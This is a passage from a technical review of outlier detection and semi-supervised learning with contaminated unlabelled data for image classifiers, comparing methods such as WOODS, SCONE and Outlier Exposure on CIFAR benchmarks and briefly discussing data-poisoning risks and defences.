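| Method | No unknown-class images | Half of those available | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 61.7 | 61.7 | 61.7 |
| PseudoLabel | 67.7 | 66.0 | 65.4 |
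| ICT | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.1 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 51.4 | 36.5 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 63.5 | 44.0 |
| MTCF, built to cope with outliers | 77.2 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| OpenMatch, built to cope with outliers | 71.3 | 59.5 | 47.3 |

Outliers in the unlabelled data hurt several methods, but not all. PseudoLabel loses little, and MTCF still performs much better than training on labelled data alone. ICT's performance hardly changes, which He and colleagues attribute to its blending of labelled and unlabelled images. But ICT also gains almost nothing from clean unlabelled data, so a simpler explanation may be that the unlabelled images barely influence it.

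The kind of outlier also matters. Adding a small amount of one unknown class raised FixMatch's score from 61.2% to 71.0%, while adding a different one instead lowered it to 50.4%. Each figure averages only three runs, so some of this difference may be noise. Most methods did worse when the unknown images were handwritten digits than when they came from other CIFAR-10 classes, although FixMatch did better with the digits.

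More recent results look much better. In *Geometric Gradient Rectification for Safe Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2026) used six known and four unknown CIFAR-10 classes, with five labelled examples per known class. Training on the labelled examples alone gave 26.7% accuracy on the known classes. Adding unlabelled data that included the unknown classes raised accuracy to 83.7% with FixMatch and 89.9% with IOMatch, which gives outliers a class of their own.

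It is odd that FixMatch does so well in Chen and colleagues' study and so badly in He and colleagues'. The latter used a different network and software toolkit, and its version of FixMatch gained nothing even from clean unlabelled data, which suggests that it wasn't working properly. Chen and colleagues also report each model at the point in training where it scored best on labelled validation images, which is a sensible way to choose a model but can hide damage that appears later. A developer can't assume either result will carry over and should always train a model on labelled data alone for comparison.

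*Diversify and Conquer* (2025) found that methods designed to reject outliers often reject too much, and then do significantly worse than methods that naively use all the data. In Chen and colleagues' results, for example, OpenMatch, which filters out suspicious images, reached 47.3%, while FixMatch reached 83.7%. With few labels, a half-hidden car and a deer can look equally strange, so a strict filter throws out both.

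High accuracy on known classes doesn't show that a model can reject deer, so Chen and colleagues also report balanced accuracy on a test set with both known and unknown classes. This is the average of the accuracies on each known class and on the unknown classes pooled as one. IOMatch scored 72.5%, down from 89.9% on known classes alone. If it had accepted every outlier and lost nothing else, the average over seven classes would still have been 77.0%, so it must also have rejected or mislabelled known images that it had classified correctly when "unknown" wasn't an option.

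A more basic reason that known-class accuracy may be a poor warning sign is that outliers affect training more like random noise than like a consistent push in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues compared the gradients from unlabelled images, meaning the directions in which those images push the network's weights, with the direction that correct labels would give. The gradients from outliers were mostly perpendicular to that direction. Difficult images from known classes did more directed harm when they had wrong labels, because their gradients often pointed the opposite way.

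The remedy removes only the part of the unlabelled gradient that opposes the labelled gradient. If the labelled data gives the gradient (1, 0) and the unlabelled data gives (−0.5, 2), the method changes the latter to (0, 2). This raised known-class accuracy by up to two points in the low-label tests. But if the gradient from a deer image is already perpendicular to the labelled gradient, the method leaves it unchanged. The network can then keep learning to classify deer as cars without getting worse at recognising cars, and a test set of known classes would not reveal the problem.

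Outliers in the unlabelled set can also be useful. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) places unfamiliar inputs in the most suitable broad category of a class hierarchy. A driving model could then label the unfamiliar delivery vehicle a "vehicle" instead of forcing it into a narrower class such as "bicycle". The method uses these broad categories as pseudo-labels and includes a mechanism against overconfident ones. With 20 labelled images per class, it matched a fully supervised model on iNaturalist19, a collection of wildlife photographs.

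These benchmarks are still easier than data from the road, where a car's camera records far more cars than bicycles. *Hub for Outliers, Spokes for Inliers* (2026) notes that several recent methods, including IOMatch, assume balanced classes and do poorly when the unlabelled data is imbalanced.

### Treating every wild input as an outlier

Outlier Exposure makes the opposite assumption about its second data source, which is supposed to contain outliers only. Katz-Samuels and colleagues gave it mixtures instead. For each training step they drew 128 labelled familiar images and 128 wild ones, and each wild image was an outlier with probability π. The outliers came from 300K Random Images, both in training and in the test below, so there was no mismatch to complicate the result:

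| Outlier share π | Expected outliers among 128 wild images | FPR95, CIFAR-100 classifier | FPR95, CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 128 | 44.29% | 10.43% |
| 0.5 | 64 | 53.70% | 16.32% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 65.40% | 24.94% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 72.18% | 30.69% |
| 0.05 | 6 | 75.33% | 33.69% |

At π = 0.05, the CIFAR-100 detector accepts three quarters of the outliers. The figures are lower on CIFAR-10, but FPR95 more than triples from the top row to the bottom row.

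Much of this comes from the two contradictory pushes on familiar images, one towards full confidence and the other towards equal probabilities. Let a = λ(1 − π), the weight of the second push. For K classes, the two pushes balance when the correct class has the probability

p_y = (1 + a/K) / (1 + a)

With three classes and λ = 0.5, this target is 1.00 when the wild data contains only outliers and 0.79 when π = 0.1. The target for deer stays at one third, but its weight in the loss, λπ, drops from 0.5 to 0.05. The network therefore gets a tenth as much useful signal about deer, along with a lot of contradictory signal about sunny cars.

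In theory, confidences of 0.79 and 0.33 are still far enough apart to separate cars from deer, but a network trained on finite data may not reach those values. It could partly satisfy both demands by memorising which familiar images carried labels and which came from the log. That would not help with a new sunny car, for which the network's confidence could be anywhere between the two.

FPR95 reflects this damage indirectly. Its threshold is always set to accept 95% of familiar test images, so if training makes the model less confident about sunny cars, the threshold has to be looser and the detector accepts more deer. A deployed system that kept its old threshold would instead reject more cars. In both cases, the detector is worse than one trained with clean outliers.

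Lowering λ weakens the contradiction and the signal from the deer by the same factor. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tried λ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 for Outlier Exposure, so the decline in the table isn't just due to one unlucky setting.

### When someone contaminates the data on purpose

Some outliers enter the deployment data by accident, but others may be inserted deliberately to change what a model learns, which is called data poisoning. If a system trains on the inputs it receives, anyone who can send it inputs can add to its future training data. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) pointed out that, for a system trained on user data, an attacker can do this just by creating an account.

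An attacker could try to cause either of the errors above. They might make an unwanted input look familiar to a model that uses self-training, or make a model trained with Outlier Exposure reject inputs it should accept. Few studies appear to test poisoned outlier sets directly, so most of the evidence comes from related systems.

The most closely related technique is test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model keeps adjusting to the unlabelled inputs it receives. Some methods update only the averages that the network uses to normalise its internal signals, while others also adjust weights. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which a few malicious inputs substantially degraded such models' performance on standard benchmarks. The attackers did not need access to the original training data.

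Attacks that lower accuracy overall, or for a whole class, are likely to be noticed. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) studies attacks that target individual inputs and are also designed to go unnoticed. A model poisoned this way could pass an ordinary accuracy check.

According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), an effective defence combines anomaly detection, robust optimisation and filtering based on how trustworthy the data is. Anomaly detection removes inputs that look unusual, which makes sense when the developer wants a clean set of familiar examples. Here it would also remove the deer, which are the reason for collecting the log.

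An attacker can target the filter itself. *Certified Defenses* compared outlier filters that the attacker couldn't influence with filters fitted to the possibly poisoned data, and found that the latter could be much weaker. As in the deer example, the cut-off moves with the data, but here the attacker chooses where it moves. Fitting the filter to the labelled training set avoids this problem if that set is trustworthy.

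The defence for test-time adaptation in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) withstood attacks prepared on a different model, including a stronger set, but collapsed against an attack designed with knowledge of the defence. A claim that a system is robust to poisoning therefore means little without a description of what the attacker knows.

A developer who retrains from a stored log has more time to guard against an attack than one whose model adapts continuously. One simple precaution is to limit how much each source contributes. If a log of 10,000 images naturally contains 500 deer, a single account can match that number of outliers by supplying another 500 images. With a limit of 20 images per account, the same attack needs 25 accounts. The developer can also keep the old model, look at the inputs on which the old and new versions disagree, and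 switch back if something looks wrong. These precautions make the attack harder, but they don't stop a patient attacker.

### Why the data is still worth using

All this might seem like a good argument for going back to a clean set of outliers collected offline. Katz-Samuels and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, at least when the outliers stay the same. The comparison below uses plain Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100, although the method isn't designed for mixtures. The figures are FPR95 in per cent:

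| Test outliers | Wild mixture, π = 0.1, outliers from the same set | Clean outliers from 300K Random Images | Mixture, π = 0.1, outliers from 300K Random Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 1.57 | 46.45 | 79.56 |
| Scenes, resized (LSUN-R) | 0.93 | 51.26 | 76.86 |
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN-C) | 3.83 | 20.08 | 58.53 |
| Textures | 27.89 | 51.31 | 74.63 |
| Places (Places365) | 60.24 | 55.66 | 78.52 |
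| Average | 18.89 | 44.95 | 73.62 |

On four of the five sets, training on a mixture that is nine-tenths familiar images works better than training on a clean but unrelated collection, often by a wide margin. The detector learns more from examples of the outliers it will meet than from clean images of something else, even when each example comes with nine familiar images wrongly labelled as outliers. The models in the left-hand column also trained for twice as long, so relevance may not account for the whole gap.

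In the right-hand column, the data is both contaminated and unrelated to the outliers to be detected. The average there is 73.62%, only about six points better than the 79.94% for softmax confidence with no outlier training (lower is better). Contamination is much easier to tolerate when the data contains the outliers to be detected.

Places365 is the exception, where the clean set gives a result almost five points better. The mixture contains the relevant outliers, but Outlier Exposure doesn't gain enough from them to make up for the contamination. On the same mixture, training that limits the error on labelled familiar images reduces FPR95 from 60.24% to 37.90%, so much of the loss comes from the method, not the data.

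## Training a detector on the unseparated mixture

The method behind the lower figure is WOODS, short for "Wild OOD detection sans Supervision", which Katz-Samuels and colleagues designed for mixtures. It trains one network to classify images and detect outliers, using labelled ID images and an unsorted log. Training has one goal and two limits:

- Reject as many wild images as possible.
- Reject no more than a share α of the labelled ID images.
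- Keep the average classification loss on the labelled images at or below a cap τ.

Pursuing the goal alone would repeat the mistake of treating every wild image as an outlier. The cap α prevents this. Sunny cars in the log look like sunny cars in the training set, so a detector that rejects the logged ones also rejects the labelled ones and soon exceeds α. Rejecting deer doesn't count towards α, because the training set contains no deer.

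### Why this works without clean outliers

Let TPR be the share of ID inputs that the detector accepts and FPR the share of outliers that it accepts. The accepted share A of the wild data is then

A = (1 − π) · TPR + π · FPR

If TPR stays fixed, A can only fall when FPR falls. Nobody has to know which images show deer, or even how many do.

Suppose a log of 10,000 images contains 1,000 deer (π = 0.1), and a detector with a TPR of 0.95 accepts 8,550 of the 9,000 familiar images. If it accepts 8,750 images in total, an accepted share A of 0.875, the other 200 must be deer, so its FPR is 20%. With the same TPR, a perfect detector would accept no deer, giving A = 0.855, and a useless one would accept 95% of everything, giving A = 0.95. These values of A differ by only 9.5 percentage points.

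Solving for FPR shows how sensitive the result is:

FPR = (A − (1 − π) · TPR) / π

An error of one point in A shifts the FPR estimate by ten points at π = 0.1 and by a hundred points, the entire scale, at π = 0.01. Chance alone produces errors in A. With 10,000 wild images, the standard error of A in the example is about 0.33 points, which gives the FPR estimate a standard error of 3.3 points. For the same FPR at π = 0.01, the standard error of the estimate is about 23 points.

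Errors in TPR matter almost as much. If the detector really accepts 94% of the familiar images in the log instead of 95%, the same accepted share of 0.875 means an FPR of 29%.

### Semi-supervised novelty detection

The idea predates its use with neural networks. Scott and Blanchard (2009) presented it in *Novelty detection*, and Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) developed it further in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*. They start with a sample of normal inputs and an unlabelled sample that may also contain novelties. They propose training a classifier to tell the two samples apart, with a cap on the share of normal inputs it rejects.

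The justification uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. Write h_in, h_out and h_wild for the probability densities of ID inputs, outliers and wild inputs. For any permitted share of rejected ID inputs, the best detector rejects the inputs with the highest ratio h_out/h_in. A developer can't estimate that ratio without examples of outliers, but can estimate the ratio for wild data, and the two are related:

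h_wild(x) / h_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · h_out(x) / h_in(x)

As long as π is above zero, both ratios rank inputs in the same order, so the best detector for separating wild from ID inputs is also the best for separating outliers from ID inputs.

Mixing outliers with ID data keeps images in the same order when ranked by density ratio, but it brings the ratios closer together. Suppose three images have outlier-to-ID ratios of 0.1, 1 and 20. If the fraction of outliers in the wild data is π = 0.1, their wild-to-ID ratios are 0.91, 1.00 and 2.90. At π = 0.01 they are 0.991, 1.00 and 1.19, and a classifier has to detect these smaller differences from a finite sample.

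A detector trained only on familiar inputs usually rejects inputs from regions where familiar inputs are rare. Blanchard and colleagues show that this is the best rule only if outliers are spread evenly over the region that familiar inputs occupy. Real outliers may instead cluster among the familiar inputs. One delivery robot might be mistaken for a bicycle, but hundreds of them would make the region around bicycles denser in the deployment log than in the training set, and comparing the two could reveal the robots' presence.

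The 2010 paper tested the method on 18 small datasets, using simple density estimates. The method had a higher AUROC than the familiar-only detector on 14 datasets at π = 0.5, on eight at π = 0.2 and on seven at π = 0.1. On the ionosphere dataset, it raised AUROC from 25.6% to 92.6% at π = 0.5 and reached 61.8% at π = 0.1. On the thyroid dataset, it lowered AUROC from 98.5% to 78.6% at π = 0.1. The smallest unlabelled samples contained fewer than ten novelties at π = 0.1, so the poor results partly reflect a lack of data.

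If π is zero, the two samples have the same distribution and the classifier can do no better than chance. To guard against this, Blanchard and colleagues added evenly scattered artificial points to the unlabelled sample. When real novelties are plentiful, they outnumber the artificial points, which then have little effect. When there are none, the artificial points make the method work like a familiar-only detector. These hybrids ranked best at π = 0.1 and 0.2. The method is harder to apply to photographs, because an image of random pixels doesn't look like anything a car will encounter.

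The mixture equation also gives a lower bound on the outlier share. FPR can't be negative, so π must be at least 1 − A/TPR. In the example with 1,000 deer, the bound is 1 − 0.875/0.95, or 7.9%, and the true share is 10%. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no useful upper bound holds for every possible distribution, because outliers can be arbitrarily hard to tell from familiar inputs.

Many machine learning researchers call this set-up positive-unlabelled (PU) learning. The learner has labelled examples of one class, called positive, and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. Here the ID images are the positives and the deer are the negatives. Blanchard and colleagues describe two kinds of earlier PU method. One kind guesses which unlabelled inputs are negative, trains on the guesses and repeats, so it is sensitive to the first guess. The other kind uses class probabilities and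 needs a known or estimated value of π. Capping the number of ID inputs the detector rejects avoids the need for π.

WOODS extends the 2010 approach mainly by training the classifier for the known classes at the same time as the detector, and by using a loss that suits neural networks.

### What the guarantee assumes

Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a version of the argument for finite data, as Proposition 3.1 of their paper. With n labelled and m wild images, a solution to the training problem satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

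loss on outliers ≤ best achievable loss + c · (ε_n + ε_m) / π

The constant c doesn't depend on the data. By similar bounds, the loss on ID images exceeds α, and the classification loss exceeds τ, by at most a multiple of ε_n. The 1/π is the same factor that magnified errors in the FPR calculation.

Each ε combines a sampling error, √(2 ln(6/δ)/k) for k images, with a term for the complexity of the model. With 25,000 labelled images, 25,000 wild ones and δ = 0.05, the bound allows an excess loss of 0.39 at π = 0.1 and 3.9 at π = 0.01, even if c = 1 and the complexity term is dropped. The loss can never exceed 1. The proposition helps show how the error grows as outliers become rarer, but it doesn't guarantee the performance of any particular detector.

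The bigger problem is the complexity term, a Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. This term has to shrink as the data grows, but a large neural network can fit random labels perfectly, so its complexity may not shrink. Such a network could meet both caps by memorising the labelled images and rejecting everything else, as it also could under Outlier Exposure.

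Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that WOODS limits memorisation by penalising large weights and by fine-tuning an existing classifier in small steps. They also conjecture that having to classify well restrains the detector. These arguments are reasonable but aren't part of the proof. The proposition also covers only two known classes, assumes that training finds the best solution, and concerns outliers from the same distribution as those in the log.

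### A loss based on the energy score

Counting rejected images gives a network nothing to follow, because a tiny change in its weights usually leaves the count unchanged. WOODS replaces the yes-or-no decision with a soft acceptance based on the energy score E(x):

a(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(s · E(x))), with s > 0

The value a(x) is close to 1 for very negative energies, exactly one half at zero, and close to 0 for high energies. The network learns the slope s along with its other weights. Training minimises the average of a(x) over wild images while keeping the average of 1 − a(x) over labelled images at or below α.

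The published formulas use a slope w where the formula here has −s, and they work only if w is negative, so the sign is worth checking when implementing the method. The discrepancy probably arises because the score in Katz-Samuels and colleagues' slides is higher for ID samples, the opposite of the paper's definition of energy.

The sigmoid makes soft acceptance and soft rejection add up to 1 for every image, just as the shares of accepted and rejected images do. The mixture equation therefore remains exact when soft shares replace counts.

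It also affects which images training changes most. The sunny car and the deer from the earlier energy example scored −9.0 and −4.0. With s = 1, their soft acceptances are 0.9999 and 0.982, so the detector initially accepts both. Training pushes on an image's energy in proportion to a(1 − a), where a is the soft acceptance, and this is about 140 times larger for the deer. Training on the log therefore raises the deer's energy first and hardly changes the car's.

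By contrast, Outlier Exposure pushes hardest on the logits when the classifier is most confident, so a familiar image in the log gets a strong push in the wrong direction. This probably helps to explain why WOODS tolerates familiar images better. The drawback is that WOODS also gives almost no push to a deer with an energy of −9.0.

The soft shares are only approximate. A labelled car with an energy of −0.5 is on the accepted side of zero but adds 0.38 to the rejection loss. So setting α = 0.05 doesn't make the detector reject exactly 5% of ID images.

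### Enforcing the two caps

WOODS gives each cap a weight in the loss and adjusts the weights during training with the augmented Lagrangian method, an established technique for optimisation under constraints. Fixed weights, like λ in Outlier Exposure, would be simpler, but the developer would have to guess them. If they were too small, the network would exceed the caps, and if they were too large, it would do too little to detect the deer.

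For each cap, let u be the overshoot, such as the average rejection loss minus α. The method adds this penalty to the loss:

ψ(u) = λu + (β/2)u² if λ + βu ≥ 0, and −λ²/(2β) otherwise

The slope of the penalty is λ + βu, or zero if that is negative. This slope is the weight that the cap currently carries. The βu part reacts to the overshoot at once, while λ changes slowly and builds up if the network keeps breaking the cap. Training goes as follows:

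1. Draw 128 labelled and 128 wild images. Add the average soft acceptance of the wild images to the two penalties, and take one gradient step on the network's weights.
2. At the end of each epoch, measure the overshoots on the labelled set. While a penalty is active, add μu to its λ, where μ is a step size. If the network is within the cap, u is negative and λ falls.
3. If an overshoot exceeds a tolerance of 0.05, multiply that cap's β by a factor γ.

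Suppose λ = 1, β = 10, μ = 1, γ = 1.1 and α = 0.05, and the average rejection loss is 0.12. The overshoot is 0.07, so the cap has a weight of 1.7. At the end of the epoch, λ rises to 1.07 and β to 11, which gives a weight of 1.84 for the same overshoot. If the rejection loss later drops to 0.03, the weight falls to 0.85 and the wild images gain influence.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues set α to 0.05 and τ to twice the pretrained classifier's loss. If that loss were 0.1, the typical probability of the correct label could fall from about 0.90 to 0.82. They tried 1.1 and 1.5 for γ, and 0.1, 1 and 2 for μ. The tolerance is added to α, so the β for rejected images grows only when their average loss exceeds 0.10. In the run they plot, the overshoot fell to within that tolerance of zero.

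The classical method solves each step on all the data, and its theory assumes a convex problem. WOODS only approximates this method because it trains a neural network, which is a non-convex problem, and uses small batches.

### Results on CIFAR

For the main experiment, Katz-Samuels and colleagues split the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images into 25,000 labelled images and 25,000 for the wild mixture. They set π to 0.1 and used the stationary setting, with five test sets and a separate model for each. The averages below are in per cent. The methods in the first four rows trained on the same labelled and wild data, and the last one used no wild data:

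| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| WOODS with a separate detection head | 7.80 | 97.43 | 75.22 |
| WOODS | 11.53 | 97.45 | 74.79 |
| Outlier Exposure | 18.89 | 95.09 | 71.65 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 19.72 | 95.19 | 73.46 |
| Mahalanobis score | 59.63 | 82.03 | 75.96 |

WOODS accepts far fewer outliers than Outlier Exposure and loses less accuracy relative to the original classifier (about one point, versus more than four). On CIFAR-10, WOODS also accepts fewer outliers, but the gap is smaller, with an average FPR95 of 3.77% versus 7.38% for Outlier Exposure.

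Energy fine-tuning, the margin-based method of Liu and colleagues, is the closest comparison because it uses the same score as WOODS. WOODS changes the loss and also uses caps to balance its goals. The experiments don't test these two changes separately, so we can't say how much of the improvement comes from the caps.

The separate detection head is a small network with 300 hidden units, attached to the classifier's last internal layer. It lowers FPR95 by almost four points but leaves AUROC unchanged. On Places365, FPR95 improves from 37.90% to 29.58%, while AUROC falls slightly, from 91.22% to 90.60%. The gain is concentrated near the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, which α = 0.05 targets. A developer who plans to use a different threshold should choose α to match and compare the two versions at that threshold.

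The mixture was also easier to learn from than a real log. The researchers mixed each batch afresh, so a small π made outliers rarer in each batch but didn't limit how many different ones the network saw during training. A real log with 25,000 familiar images and π = 0.1 would contain only about 2,800 outliers. The researchers also chose the settings using clean outliers, which a developer may not have.

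### Where the advantage ends

WOODS helps most when outliers are scarce. The next figures are FPR95 in per cent for CIFAR-100 models, with outliers from 300K Random Images in both the wild data and the test:

| Outlier share π | WOODS | Energy fine-tuning | Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 62.48 | 66.91 | 75.33 |
| 0.1 | 55.51 | 64.24 | 72.18 |
| 0.2 | 49.87 | 56.07 | 65.40 |
| 0.5 | 45.00 | 48.12 | 53.70 |
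| 1.0 | 45.61 | 43.42 | 44.29 |

At π = 0.05, WOODS beats Outlier Exposure by almost 13 points. When the wild data contains only outliers, the differences among the three methods are within the noise. WOODS gets worse as π falls, as the theory predicts, and at π = 0.05 it still accepts more than 60% of these outliers. One response is SAL, a method in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), which keeps the same mixture model but selects candidate outliers before training the detector.

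The results are mixed when training uses pure outliers from the random images and testing uses other sets. Outlier Exposure does better on textures and on house numbers, where its FPR95 is 46.45%, compared with 62.13% for WOODS. WOODS does better on both sets of LSUN scenes. A developer who already has a clean outlier set has little reason to prefer WOODS, which is also harder to train.

Outliers that closely resemble the known classes are a more serious problem. In *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020) tested several detectors on such data. They treated 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes as known and the other 50 as unknown, and half of the unlabelled images were outliers. A network trained to separate labelled from unlabelled images reached an AUROC of only 66%. A PU method that was given the true value of π reached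 53%, barely better than guessing. An ordinary ensemble of classifiers, which ignored the unlabelled images, reached 78%.

The same labelled-versus-unlabelled network scored 100% when the outliers came from a very different dataset. The comparison doesn't include WOODS, whose classification cap and energy score might help. But the main WOODS results used outliers from other image collections, so they give little evidence of how it would handle 50 unfamiliar classes from the same collection as the familiar ones.

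Țifrea and colleagues' own method, ERD, relies on the fact that a network learns some labels sooner than others. For the driving model, it would fine-tune several copies of the classifier on the labelled images and the whole log. One copy would train with every logged image labelled "car", another with every logged image labelled "bicycle". The network is slow to learn the label "bicycle" for a sunny car, because many labelled images contradict it, but learns it quickly for a deer, because none do. Training stops when accuracy on held-out labelled images begins to fall. By then the copies should agree about sunny cars and disagree about deer, and the amount of disagreement is the outlier score.

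ERD reached 81% on the CIFAR-100 test, slightly better than the ordinary ensemble. Țifrea and colleagues prove that early stopping works in this way for a two-layer network on neatly clustered data, but the evidence for larger networks is experimental.

WOODS has also proved difficult to train outside the original benchmarks. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, applied it to photographs of apple leaves in five classes, four of them diseases. The wild data contained 1,505 leaf images and 1,600 unrelated images. The test outliers came from other sources, so this was the non-stationary setting. FPR95 and accuracy are in per cent:

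| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | None | 100.0 | 94.2 | 100.0 | 93.4 |
| WOODS | Mixed with leaves | 85.8 | 59.7 | 84.7 | 91.6 |
| Outlier Exposure | Clean | 55.1 | 27.6 | 84.7 | 93.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | Clean | 30.6 | 23.1 | 21.2 | 92.3 |

WOODS improves on softmax confidence but does much worse than energy fine-tuning. The comparison favours the methods that received clean outliers, and Shah didn't test those methods on the mixture. The comparison still shows how much a developer might gain by sorting the data first.

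In Shah's first attempts, the β for rejected ID images grew beyond 20, accuracy on held-out images dropped by 20% and the energies of familiar images rose from about −8 towards 0. Training became stable after Shah reduced μ from 0.1 to 0.001, raised α to 0.1 and limited β to 5. Shah blames the large step size, but the rise in energy is puzzling because a larger β should lower the energies of familiar images. A slope with the wrong sign would produce this pattern, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether that was the cause. A developer should plot λ, β and the average ID energy during training, since all three would have revealed the failure early.

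Even when training is stable, WOODS doesn't penalise rejecting snowy cars. The caps apply only to labelled images, all of them sunny, so rejecting a snowy car counts as much towards the objective as rejecting a deer. If half the log shows known classes in snow and a tenth shows deer, rejecting all the snowy images can lower the accepted share by up to 50 points, compared with at most 10 for rejecting all the deer.

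## Keeping known classes recognisable in new conditions

Katz-Samuels and colleagues designed WOODS for a log that contains only familiar images and outliers. Bai and colleagues tested what happens when the log also contains known classes under new conditions. They fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with 25,000 labelled images and their default mixture of 40% ordinary images, 50% images with Gaussian noise and 10% outliers. The noisy images stand in for the snowy cars.

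The table gives percentage accuracy on noisy test images. In each row, the log and the test contain the same kind of outlier.

| Outliers | No wild data | WOODS | Outlier Exposure | Energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 75.05 | 52.76 | 37.61 | 20.74 |
| Places (Places365) | 75.05 | 54.58 | 35.98 | 19.86 |
| Scenes, cropped (LSUN-C) | 75.05 | 76.90 | 41.37 | 32.55 |
| Scenes, resized (LSUN-R) | 75.05 | 78.75 | 46.89 | 32.91 |
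| Textures | 75.05 | 83.14 | 44.71 | 49.34 |

With house numbers as outliers, all three methods make the classifier much worse at recognising noisy images. Energy fine-tuning lowers accuracy on these images to 20.74%, while guessing among ten classes would give 10%. The drop doesn't show up in accuracy on clean images, which is 94.86% for WOODS and 94.84% for the original classifier.

WOODS does better than the original classifier on three of the five outlier sets, so the damage depends heavily on the outliers. It also depends on how much of the log consists of noisy images. With house numbers as outliers, WOODS correctly classifies 76.44% of noisy test images when the log contains no noisy images, 73.65% when a tenth of the log is noisy, 65.55% when a fifth is, and 52.76% when half is.

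*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that Outlier Exposure improved a network's detection of most semantic shifts but significantly hurt its accuracy under covariate shift. Outlier Exposure normally uses a cleaned outlier set, so contaminated outliers probably aren't the whole problem. Even clean outliers may teach a network to be unsure about anything unusual.

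### Why the predictions flatten

Outlier Exposure trains the network towards equal class probabilities on every wild image, so it directly flattens predictions on snowy cars. The two energy-based methods flatten them indirectly, by raising the energy. The energy falls at a rate of p_k, the probability of class k, as the logit f_k increases. Training that raises the energy therefore lowers each logit in proportion to its class's probability, so the largest logit falls fastest.

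Suppose a classifier gives an image of a snowy car logits of 4, 2 and 1 for car, lorry and bicycle. The predicted probability of "car" is 0.84 and the energy is −4.17. A gradient step of size 2 on the logits that raises the energy changes them to about 2.31, 1.77 and 0.92. The energy rises to −2.92, but the probability of "car" drops to 0.55.

Small steps of this kind would bring the logits closer together without changing their order if they acted on the logits alone. But a real network uses the same weights for all images, and once the gap is small, a little noise can put "lorry" ahead. The cap on classification loss doesn't prevent this, because the labelled images are all clean.

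### A margin for familiar images

Bai and colleagues' method, SCONE, requires labelled images to have energies well below the detector's boundary at zero. The required level is the margin η, a negative number. Training then has this goal and these limits:

- Minimise the share of wild images with E(x) ≤ 0.
- Keep the share of labelled images with E(x) ≥ η at or below α.
- Keep the classification error on labelled images at or below τ.

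SCONE is the same as WOODS when η = 0, and it keeps the rest of the WOODS method for other values of η, including the sigmoid losses and the way the caps are enforced. In the soft version, the penalty on a labelled image depends on E(x) − η instead of E(x).

With η = −10 and α = 0.05, at least 95% of labelled images should have energies below −10. The sunny car from the earlier example has an energy of −9.0, which is well inside the WOODS boundary but above −10. In a ten-class problem, an energy below −10 requires the largest logit to be above 7.7.

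SCONE has no labels for snowy cars, but Bai and colleagues expect that lowering the energy of sunny cars will also lower the energy of snowy ones, because their features are similar. The goal of rejecting wild images still pushes their energy up, but, as in WOODS, this push weakens at low energies. With a slope of 1, it is about 2,300 times weaker at an energy of −10 than at −2.

The next table shows the effect of the margin when the outliers are house numbers. All figures except η are percentages. The last column gives the share of a held-out mixture that the detector rejects at an energy threshold of zero.

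| Margin η | Accuracy, noisy | Accuracy, clean | FPR95 | Mixture rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no margin) | 52.76 | 94.86 | 2.11 | 58.5 |
| −1 | 55.55 | 94.88 | 2.56 | 57.5 |
| −2 | 58.47 | 95.00 | 3.19 | 55.5 |
| −10 | 84.69 | 94.65 | 10.86 | 17.3 |
| −20 | 84.57 | 94.81 | 19.04 | 16.2 |
| −50 | 84.56 | 94.83 | 19.24 | 16.2 |

Noisy images and outliers together make up 60% of the mixture, so without a margin the detector appears to reject nearly all of them. At η = −10, it rejects 17.3% of the mixture. If these rejections include every outlier, the detector rejects at most 15% of the noisy images. As before, neither accuracy nor FPR95 reflects the rejections.

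The big improvement comes somewhere between −2 and −10, but Bai and colleagues tested no values between those two. Beyond −10, accuracy stays the same, but the detector accepts almost twice as many outliers.

The margin may not be the only reason for the improvement. With SCONE, accuracy on noisy images rises from 76.52% when the log contains none to 86.18% when they make up nine tenths of it. A margin on clean images alone wouldn't produce this pattern, so the noisy images themselves must help, even though training tries to reject them. They may change the network's normalisation averages, as some test-time adaptation methods do on purpose. This might also explain why WOODS does so well with textures, but the experiments don't test it.

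### Choosing between two kinds of error

Better classification usually comes with worse detection. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Bai and colleagues again used Gaussian noise for the covariate shift, with plant photographs as outliers. SCONE had higher accuracy on noisy images than WOODS (65.34% compared with 44.46%), but also a higher FPR95 (27.13% compared with 10.50%).

They also tried 19 ways of corrupting CIFAR-10 images, with house numbers as outliers throughout. These six cover most of the range, and the figures are per cent:

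| Corruption | Accuracy, WOODS | Accuracy, SCONE | FPR95, WOODS | FPR95, SCONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted glass | 38.22 | 69.32 | 1.63 | 12.80 |
| Gaussian noise | 52.76 | 84.69 | 2.11 | 10.86 |
| Motion blur | 82.54 | 91.95 | 0.47 | 9.15 |
| Snow | 88.10 | 90.85 | 2.42 | 13.22 |
| Fog | 94.69 | 94.71 | 1.06 | 1.35 |
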